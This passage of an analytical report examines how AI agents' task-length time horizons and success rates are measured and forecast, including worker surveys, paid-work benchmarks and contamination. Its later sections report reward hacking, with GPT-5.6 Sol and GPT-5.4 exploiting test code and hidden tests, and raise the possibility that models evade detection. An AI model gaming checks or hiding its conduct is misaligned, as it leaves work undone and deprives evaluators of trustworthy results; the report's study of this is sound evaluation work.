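| 24 hours | 13% | 54% |

A horizon calculated from the last column would be absurd, because the curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at about three seconds. Its slope, b, is 0.08 in METR's units, far below the 0.25 that METR requires to treat a horizon as meaningful.

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curve is much flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that nearly every model passes, but removing the shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope. Errors in workers' estimates of human time flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Curves for individual models were about as flat as the combined one. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task probably matters most, since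 METR's tasks tend to have one correct result and theirs often don't.

The format of the tasks seems to matter more than their subject. The slope for O\*NET's computer and mathematical occupations was almost the same as for the whole sample. Those tasks took people 20 hours on average, but the model received a paragraph and replied once, in at most 700 words. METR's agents have to take many actions in a row, and a mistake in the middle can ruin everything after it. Providing all the facts in the scenario removes much of what makes a 20-hour job long. The survey covers far more of the economy than METR's suite, but it is therefore a weaker test of whether AI can carry out long work.

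How steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer also affects whether automation will be sudden. If it falls steeply, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at one set of tasks after another, which Mertens and colleagues call "crashing waves". If it falls gradually, AI improves slowly at everything, which they call "rising tides". They found a rising tide in nearly every group of occupations, with newer models better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length.

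Success rates are rising fairly fast. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from 60% to 70% on tasks that take an hour and a half. This implies that the time horizon doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. But success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a gain of two percentage points is enough to double the horizon, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates.

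A better comparison is how long a model series takes to go from 10% to 90% success on tasks of one fixed length. On METR's suite, with a slope (b) of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, this takes about two and a half years. At the pace of the worker survey, it would take about 12 years. Doubling times from different sets of tasks are therefore comparable only if the slopes are similar, and tasks with a shorter doubling time can still be automated much more slowly.

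Mertens and colleagues project that, if the pace holds, the best models will give usable answers on 88 to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They call this an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. They conclude that workers and governments should have several years of warning, but that people who do text-based work will have few tasks to switch to, because AI is improving at all of them.

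### Why short tasks remain undone

In its 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks.

Part of the essay's answer is that time horizons depend on the field. It repeats Tamay Besiroglu's point that an analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. As an example of a short horizon, it cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on an ordinary computer. People completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best AI system completed 42.5%.

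Epoch AI expected the best OSWorld score to pass 85% by the end of 2025. Progress was fast, but slower than that. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on a corrected version of the test. METR estimated the model's time horizon in software at 12 hours, yet it had only just matched people on two-minute tasks with a mouse and keyboard. Computer use is therefore much weaker evidence than it was of something AI can't do, but it still shows how much one model's time horizons can differ between kinds of task.

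The essay also argues that many jobs require a success rate well above 50%, and that real tasks are hard to separate from their context. Its author went through emails he had received. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would have to know what the two people had said. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording people's conversations raises problems of privacy, security and manners that no improvement in the model will solve.

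This is mainly an objection to the level of the trend, and the essay treats it as one. It advises readers to put more weight on METR's doubling time than on the horizon at any moment. It does explain why a five-minute email can be harder to hand over to an AI than a five-hour programming problem.

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the models have to gather context for themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. AI had failed every task in an attempt the previous February. But a report that meets two thirds of the requirements goes back to its author, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)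 found that none of the six models it tested, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Two tests drawn from paid work

The most direct way to test whether AI can do paid work is to give it some. Two benchmarks do this, and for a long time their results suggested opposite answers.

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project comes with a brief, a price and a finished product. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Human evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on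 which they judge the AI's product to be at least as good.

GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model equalled or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

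| | Worker survey (Mertens and colleagues) | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Scenarios written by GPT-5 from a government catalogue | Professionals' versions of their own work | Projects that freelancers had completed for pay |
| What the AI delivers | Up to 700 words of text | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Finished files, including 3D models, video and audio |
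| Who judges | One worker, rating each answer separately | A professional, comparing two products | Evaluators, comparing it with the freelancer's product |
| Score | 60% usable unedited (models from 2023 to 2025) | About 71% as good or better (GPT-5.2) | 2.5% as good or better (GPT-5.2) |

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with a professional, so a stricter standard can't be the main reason for the gap. The products differ much more than the standards do. Language models are good at producing documents, but an architect's floor plan has to agree with the 3D model and the rendered pictures, and making all three means operating several professional programs. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture.

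The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an AI agent tuned to agree with them on older models. The agent gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI evaluator that can't use the software well enough to inspect a 3D model has the same weakness as the AI whose work it is scoring.

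The Remote Labor Index also records how long each freelancer took. AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't fit this work. For example, AI can't transcribe music well, although a skilled person does it quickly. But it takes only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. The recorded times come from people who had done the jobs, so bad estimates are a less likely explanation for this result than for the flat curve in the worker survey. However, models were then passing so few projects that a pattern could easily have been missed.

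Scores have since risen a great deal. The best agent completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) at the launch in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% the following July. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the ranking of 10 November 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2 first at 41.3% (99 projects) and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 21.3%.

The Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months, but a percentage can't keep doubling for long because it can't exceed 100. Odds have no such ceiling and allow a comparison with the other tests. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose about 27-fold in a year, or about 11-fold excluding Fable 5.2. They grow about sixfold a year for tasks of a fixed length on METR's suite, and about 1.4-fold a year in the worker survey.

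AI performance has improved faster on this test, where it began far behind, than on METR's. That counts against the view that progress is fast only on programming problems that a computer can score. Some of the gain came from better testing conditions, though. For the July results, the testers gave the models more professional software and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, which is not far below the median price of hiring the freelancer.

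Even these projects are tidier than most jobs. The client has already decided what to order and written it down, and Welingelichte Kringen notes that the test includes no conversations with clients or work that lasts months.

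## How success falls with task length, and which success rate to require

A time horizon depends heavily on the success rate it assumes. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, so asking for 80% instead of 50% cut the horizon by a factor of nearly 11. In METR's formula, the horizon at a success rate p is

T(p) = T50 / 2^(logit p / b)

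where T50 is the 50% horizon and b is the slope of the agent's curve. The flatter the curve, the more the horizon shrinks as the requirement rises. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know the horizon at 95% or 99%, where METR has very little data, so the answer depends on which curve one assumes.

### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then halves over a fixed length of task, much as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed time:

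P(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

An agent with a two-hour horizon completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Solving for the length at which the chance is p gives

T(p) = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 1/69. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate divides the horizon by about ten.

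One would expect a constant failure rate if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step ruined the whole task. A constant rate would explain why an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, since it has to succeed on both days. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

METR's logistic curve is similar in the middle to the curve for a constant failure rate, but it falls more slowly on long tasks. GPT-5's logistic curve gives it a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task, while a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives 9%. Judging by eye, Ord thought the two curves fitted METR's early data about equally well, and he preferred the constant rate because it has one adjustable parameter instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two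 kinds of curve on mathematical programming puzzles and found that they ranked models in nearly the same order.

The table compares the constant-rate predictions with METR's curve for four models on the original suite. METR reported the 50% and 80% horizons, and the last column extends its curve to 99%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80%, constant rate | 80%, METR | 99%, constant rate | 99%, METR's curve |
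|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 51 sec | 38 sec |
| o3 | 94 min | 30 min | 20 min | 82 sec | 33 sec |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 2 min | 29 sec |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 4 min | 7 sec |

The constant rate's prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, but for Opus 4.5 the predicted 80% horizon is more than three times as long as the one METR reported.

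### Explaining the gap for Opus 4.5

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from the fit, since METR derives both from a single two-parameter curve that a few unexpected results can flatten. *How to game the METR plot* reported that successes on tasks of eight hours or more had raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. The figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction, which made the curves steeper. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions, errors in the human completion times also lower the 80% horizon, because an agent that fails a long task mislabelled as short looks unreliable on short tasks.

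METR's alternative fits cut the 50% horizon by at most 35% and at most double the 80% horizon. Applying both changes to Opus 4.5 would give a 50% horizon of 188 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, compared with the 60 minutes a constant rate would predict. That would close most of the gap, but nobody has shown that a single fit makes both changes for this model. METR's newer suite closes only part of the gap. In the discussion under Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Thomas Kwa of METR gave 42 minutes as the 80% horizon of what he took to be Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on that suite was 5 hours 20 minutes, from which a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 103 minutes.

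Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same gap even if the failure rate on each task were constant. Suppose an agent never fails on half of the tasks and has a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. It would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks (all of the easy half and 60% of the hard half) and 50% of 289-minute tasks (all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half), which matches Opus 4.5's two horizons. Real tasks must vary more smoothly, since success in this example never falls below 50%, but any mixture of constant rates gives a curve with a longer tail than a single rate does. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

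Agents might also become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because they recover from errors, or because those that misunderstand the task fail early. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which medical statisticians use for survival times and which adds one constant, κ, to Ord's formula:

P(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^κ)

The failure rate stays constant during a task if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. Ord had noticed that people still completed over 20% of tasks much longer than their 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would complete less than 1% of 12-hour tasks. Hamilton took this as a sign that people correct their errors better than agents do.

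In February 2026, Ord accepted the result, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. But a falling rate doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5 either. With a κ of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, and its actual horizon of 27 minutes requires a κ of about 0.48. So Ord had expected the model to have an unusually low κ, closer to that of humans. He was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents, and he suspected noise.

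### Whether agents really fail less as they go

Hamilton's curve describes how success varies across tasks of different lengths, which isn't the same as what happens during one task. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* shows how a similar curve can arise when nothing changes along the way. It assumes that the hardest step decides the outcome, and that longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain a very hard step. In its simplest version, the task and the agent each draw a number of random values, in proportion to the task's length and the agent's ability, and the agent succeeds if it holds the highest value. Since every draw is equally likely to be the highest, the chance of success is

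P(t) = T50 / (T50 + t)

This is METR's logistic curve with b fixed at ln(2), or 0.69. The slopes METR fitted by early 2025 were mostly a little flatter, as expected if human time is an imprecise measure of difficulty. On this curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. Ord replied that it is more natural to assume an agent must pass every step in turn, with some steps harder than others, and that his constant rate and the hardest-step model are two extremes of this assumption.

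Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show whether failure rates fall, stay constant or rise during each task. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the same curve in all three cases. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about when failures occur. If the failure rate is constant throughout each task, completing a one-hour task in two separate runs is as likely as completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. The curve for succeeding twice should then lie one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for succeeding once. The gap is larger if failures are concentrated early in a task, because two runs mean two risky starts, and smaller if they are concentrated late.

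Zhao estimated this distance from METR's published runs and found no model for which it was clearly more than one doubling. It was clearly less than one doubling for the five strongest models on the original suite, which suggests that failures become more likely as a task goes on, perhaps because mistakes accumulate. This result is fragile, since on TH1.1 it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same among long tasks as among short ones. And the pattern could simply mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. To find out, researchers would have to run agents on versions of the same task at several lengths. There is therefore good evidence that success falls more gradually than Ord first proposed, but little evidence that agents get more reliable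 during a task.

### The objection that 50% is too low

After METR's May 2026 reading for Claude Mythos Preview, some commentators said that the model had broken METR's chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answered that METR's suite had run out of tasks only at the "arbitrary 50% success level", and that it had plenty of room left at 80% and even more at 95%. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and says a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. He added that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knew whether those horizons would keep growing.

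A year earlier, Epoch AI had tried to estimate how short such a horizon would be. For the best model of early 2025, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% multiplied the odds of success by four and divided the horizon by four. Going from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by about a hundred, so by the same proportion a one-hour horizon would shrink to less than a minute.

Epoch AI called this a naive extrapolation, and the results for later models illustrate the problem. In the table above, the same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 7 seconds for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 had longer horizons at both 50% and 80%. The curve had probably become flatter, for the reasons already given, and extending it to 99% greatly magnified the effect. Agents are unlikely to have become five times worse at reliable work during 2025. The 99% horizon also depends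 on which curve is used. Ord reports that the Weibull curve, one of his two-constant alternatives, puts it at a twentieth of what the logistic curve gives, while Hamilton found that the two fit METR's data about equally well.

The objection is strongest as a claim about level. In METR's first paper, as Ord notes, 80% horizons doubled every 213 days and 50% horizons every 212. Witkin, who rejects METR's chart on other grounds, also grants that the two improved at similar rates. If all horizons double together, a stricter requirement delays a milestone by a fixed number of doublings:

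| Requirement and curve | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay at an 89-day doubling time | Delay at 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, constant rate | 1.6 | 5 months | 11 months |
| 80%, Opus 4.5's curve | 3.4 | 10 months | 2 years |
| 99%, constant rate | 6.1 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 99%, GPT-5's curve | 8.1 | 2 years | 4.6 years |
| 99%, Opus 4.5's curve | 11.3 | 2.8 years | 6.4 years |

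Moss's straight-line model gives a similar delay. It forecasts that the horizon at 80% success, on a task picked at random, will reach one month in October 2030, 25 months after the horizon at 50% does. If Moss overestimated how much tasks of the same length differ, the true gap is shorter.

The evidence is less clear on whether 80% horizons are still growing as fast as 50% horizons. On the original suite, the 50% horizon grew nearly fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon grew less than twofold. But the AI Security Institute estimates that METR's 80% horizons double every 4.2 months, which is much faster than the original doubling time of seven months, though slower than the recent one of about three months for 50% horizons. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, which is reasonable but untested.

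### Retries, checks and human error

An agent that succeeds half the time is still useful to someone who can throw away its failures. One reader replied to Marcus that many programmers run the agent, review the result and keep what works. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, and a 99% chance in seven.

Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. GPT-5, for instance, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, and always passed or always failed the others. If it has an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks, four tries raise its success rate on tasks near that horizon from 50% to about 65%, and no number of tries raises it above 67%. Retries can overcome accidental failures, but they don't help when a task contains a step the agent can't do.

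The same pattern makes agents more dependable on the tasks they can do. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring success on all four runs shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3. If GPT-5's runs were independent, this requirement would shorten its horizon nearly eightfold. A company that learns which kinds of task an agent always completes could therefore get much better results than its average success rate would imply.

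Retries also become expensive on long tasks, as readers can explore in the interactive model *The Half-Life Tax*. If the failure rate is constant, an agent needs an average of two attempts per success at its 50% horizon, four on tasks twice that long and eight on tasks three times that long, and each attempt is longer too. The cost of having a person do the task grows only in proportion to its length.

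Another reply is that people fail these tasks too. Epoch AI gave this little weight, because METR's baseliners often failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an employee hired for the job. The evidence for the reply is better on easy work. In its note on modelling, METR mentions research that found people fail at trivial tasks between one in 200 and one in 100 times. People therefore don't reach 99.9% on a single unchecked attempt either, and organisations get reliable results from them by checking their work.

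### Matching the requirement to the work

The success rate an agent needs depends mostly on how much effort it takes to check its work and how much harm an undetected mistake would do. Suppose a person would need H hours to do a task and V hours to check an agent's attempt, which succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the person does the task by hand. Ignoring the cost of running the agent, the expected human time is V + (1 − p) × H, so using the agent saves time only if p is greater than V/H.

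For a two-hour task, the result depends on the check as follows:

| Time to check | Success rate needed to save time | Result at 50% success | Result at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | saves 50 minutes | saves 104 minutes |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 83% | loses 40 minutes | saves 14 minutes |

Speeding up a program is easy to check, because a timer and a set of tests show most of what matters. The 50% horizon may even be too strict a measure for this work. A legal memo or a review of scientific papers is closer to work that is hard to check, if the checker has to read the same sources to find out whether the agent missed something. An 80% horizon is about the minimum for such work, and even 95% saves little time until the checker trusts the agent enough to read less.

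When an error would be ruinous and nobody would catch it in time, the required success rate depends on the size of the loss. If a person would take H hours to do the task and a mistake would take L hours to fix, giving the task to an unchecked agent saves time only when its success rate p is greater than 1 − H/L. For a two-hour change to a payment system, where a mistake might take 1,000 hours to fix, the agent has to succeed more than 99.8% of the time. A reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten lowers the requirement, since an agent that succeeds 98% of the time then leaves uncaught errors in only 0.2% of tasks, though the reviewer's time reduces the saving.

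The success rate a forecast should require depends on what it predicts. A forecast that agents will speed up AI research can rely partly on the 50% horizon, because researchers can often test code and measure results with little effort. A forecast that agents will replace employees and work unsupervised needs a horizon at a much higher success rate. Those employees' jobs also include more of the messy work that agents do worse on, and much of that work takes a lot of effort to check. The higher success rate and the messier work each push the forecast date back, and the two delays add up.

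### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks without a failure, so even a perfect record on that many would only just show that its failure rate is below 1%. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, spanning one second to 30 hours. Covering that span would take around 5,000 tasks if each range were one doubling wide. Running the same few tasks many times would not be enough, because the aim is to find the unusual kind of task that makes the agent fail.

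Measuring a 99% horizon also requires tasks that are almost free of flaws. If 2% of them are impossible because of a broken scorer or a missing file, a perfect agent scores 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. The same flaws barely affect a 50% horizon, shortening GPT-5's by about 5%. When METR prepared TH1.1, it changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking, according to its release note. Tasks that allow reward hacking inflate the measured horizon, because an agent can pass them without doing the work.

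Most of the new tasks would have to be very short, because those are the tasks on which agents might reach 99%, and METR says that short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. Hamilton estimates that for failure rates around one in 10,000, even telling the logistic and Weibull curves apart would take more than 10,000 tasks.

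## Cheating and training aimed at the test

Even a task with no flaws overstates an agent's ability if its model learned the solution in training. A developer can also lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on many tasks similar to METR's. During the test, an agent can pass by exploiting the scoring, which is called reward hacking. This is different from writing code that passes the tests but that reviewers reject, because in that case the agent did attempt the job. Leaked solutions and reward hacking lengthen the measured horizon without reflecting any useful skill. Training on similar tasks is harder to judge, because models also get better at a kind of work by practicing it.

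### Leaked tasks

METR keeps most of its tasks private. When it tests an open model through an outside provider, it requires the provider to retain no data. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 have public statements and solutions: one SWAA task, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. Each came with a request not to train on it.

If models had memorised the public tasks, removing those tasks should shorten the models' horizons. METR found that many recent models' 80% horizons fell somewhat without them. The only large change in a 50% horizon was a 40% fall for Claude Opus 4.6.

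Memorisation is not the most likely reason for that fall. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed every run of all but six public tasks, so the newer model could improve only on those six. It improved on four RE-Bench problems and one HCAST task, but failed every run of the sixth. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems, and a leak would not explain its strength on other optimisation problems.

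The comparison is an imperfect test for leaks. Removing the public tasks removes every RE-Bench problem, so it changes the kinds of work tested as well as the models' possible exposure to the tasks. The comparison also can't detect leaks among the private tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that a task is private only as far as METR knows. A contributor could have reused the idea elsewhere or shared a solution, and someone else could have posted a summary of it. Only dates can rule out a leak with certainty. The contributor wrote their task in April 2024, so no model built before then can have trained on it.

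METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, provides another check. If the original tasks had leaked into newer models' training data, the added tasks should have reduced those models' advantage over older ones. Instead, GPT-5's horizon was about 28 times GPT-4's on the old suite and about 61 times on the new one. The horizon of Opus 4.5, released three months after GPT-5, did fall from 2.1 to 1.5 times GPT-5's, but a change that small could easily be noise.

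This is fairly good evidence that leaks did not produce the long-run trend, but it would be stronger if the added tasks had been new. METR says they were HCAST tasks it had left out of the first paper and that later passed its quality checks, so some may be as old as the originals. They also resemble the originals, so a model trained on tasks of that kind would have had the same advantage on both suites.

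### Training on similar tasks

A developer can see from METR's published list of topics what kinds of problem to train on, then generate similar ones or pay a data vendor to write them. Developers could do this without intending to beat METR's test, because they want models that can program, do machine-learning research and find security holes anyway.

The evidence that training aimed at the test has lengthened horizons is indirect, since the leading companies don't publish the tasks they train on. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with driving gains in coding and mathematics. Horizons have also grown faster since 2024, as companies spent more on such training, though part of that speed-up may be a one-time gain. Both facts are consistent with either training aimed at the test or training that taught broadly useful skills.

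Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench show how hard it is to separate training aimed at the test from real improvement. The RE-Bench problems account for almost all of the difference between the model's time horizon with the public tasks and without them. If Anthropic had trained it heavily on optimisation problems in general, we would expect both this pattern and its good results on other optimisation problems. But the model would then really be better at optimisation, which would help anyone who needs a faster training script.

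The objection only slightly weakens a forecast that agents will complete longer software tasks of the kind METR uses. It weakens forecasts about other work more, because inferring ability in other fields from software horizons relies on past correlations between fields. Those correlations come partly from models whose developers had not concentrated so much training on software. Concentrated training can teach models some real software skill while making software horizons a worse guide to their ability in other fields.

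Results outside software weaken this objection somewhat. On the Remote Labor Index, which includes architecture and animation, the odds of success have risen faster than on METR's suite. Companies may be training for that work too. If so, automation could still spread quickly. Its pace would depend on how fast companies can build good training tasks for each field, and fields where such tasks are hard to build would be automated last.

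### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR looks for reward hacking after every evaluation. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to re-score them. By default, METR counts a run with confirmed cheating as a failure.

The problem has grown since the first time horizons came out. In June 2025, METR reported that it had seen increasingly clear examples of cheating over the previous few months, with AI systems getting impossibly high scores. In 2026, the choice of scoring rule began to change the headline figures. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code count as successes. The article is labeled "AI-Generated" and describes preliminary results, so its figures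 should be treated with some caution.

The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. In its June report on the model, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more of this than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another task it got at the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

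| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart. The scoring rule alone therefore makes a difference of more than 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 89 days, or more than two and a half years if they double every 207 days.

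### Why the scores diverge

The longest task in TH1.1 takes a person 30 hours, so the horizons of 71 and 270 hours come from extending the fitted curve past the data. This extension depends on a small number of long tasks. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and if they count equally, changing the result on three of them changes the success rate on the 31 by about ten percentage points.

Suppose an agent passes 95% of 15-minute tasks, and its success rate on 16-hour tasks depends on how one scores the cheating. A logistic curve through those two points gives these horizons:

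| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 31 hours |
| 70% | 86 hours |
| 80% | 648 hours |

Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the horizon by 1.6, while going from 70% to 80% multiplies it by 7.5. Extra successes on long tasks make the curve flatter, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, failures on the many longer tasks would keep the curve from flattening so much, but near the top of the suite there are few longer tasks left to fail.

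This also means the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show how much more the newer model cheated. Counting cheating as success multiplied the horizon by 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a modest rise in cheating could produce most of that difference once the estimated horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the suite.

Each rule amounts to an assumption about what the agent would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would always have failed, which underrates an agent that could have done the task without the shortcut. Counting it as success assumes that the agent would always have passed. If METR caught all the cheating, the right figure lies between the results of these two rules, apart from sampling error. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It also biases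 the estimate upward if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, because the remaining runs are then the ones that were going well.

The standard rule seems the most sensible of the three for predicting what agents will do in a job, since an agent that games the check leaves the work undone. The best way to judge what an agent could do is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so some of the gap between the scores may come from the test's design.

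METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) That is a reasonable way to assess one model's risks, but a forecaster can't then cite the model as new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret the result.

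Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* observes that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours is about level with that of Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos Preview. Under the standard rule, then, GPT-5.6 Sol made no advance on Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. If cheating counts as success, its time horizon is more than twenty times as long as Opus 4.6's. Someone could therefore argue either that growth had stalled or that it had exploded, depending on which rule they chose.

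### A higher level or a steeper slope

Leaks can't steepen the trend for long, because there are 34 public tasks and memorising them can't help a model that already passes them all. Training on similar tasks doesn't have this limit, since companies can keep making longer and more varied ones. Such training could keep horizons on METR's suite growing quickly while progress on other work was slower.

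METR's standard rule removes the reward hacking that METR detects, so only the cheating it misses can affect the slope. Missed cheating makes the slope steeper only if it exaggerates horizons more with each generation of models.

Later tests don't show cheating rising steadily with capability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives reward-hacking rates from the testing company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. If METR's tasks showed the same pattern, cheating would depend more on which company trained a model than on when it was trained. Counting cheating as success would then scatter the points around the trend line more than it would steepen the line.

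However, Gray Swan's scenarios are not METR's tasks, and a low rate could also mean that models have learned to evade detection. METR wrote in June that it would worry about this if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies. If models did evade detection, more cheating would be scored as success, and horizons could grow faster than ability even if models cheated no more often than before. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could lead a model to hide what it is doing.

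METR could check whether the old suite overstates the growth rate of time horizons or only their level by running older and newer models on the same new private tasks. Suppose two models released a year apart have horizons that differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings, on the old suite. If both lose half their horizon on new tasks of equal difficulty, the old suite overstated the level, but the doubling time is still three months. If only the newer model loses half, the ratio falls to 8, and the true doubling time is four months. The new tasks don't need to match the old ones exactly in difficulty, because the ratio between the models matters more than either horizon.

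The choice of tasks would help to identify the cause:

| Source of the extra length | Where newer models' advantage over older ones should shrink |
|---|---|
| Leaked tasks | New private tasks of the same kinds, written after the newer models' training |
| Training on similar tasks | New tasks of kinds that companies have had little reason to train on |
| Undetected reward hacking | The same tasks with the loopholes closed |

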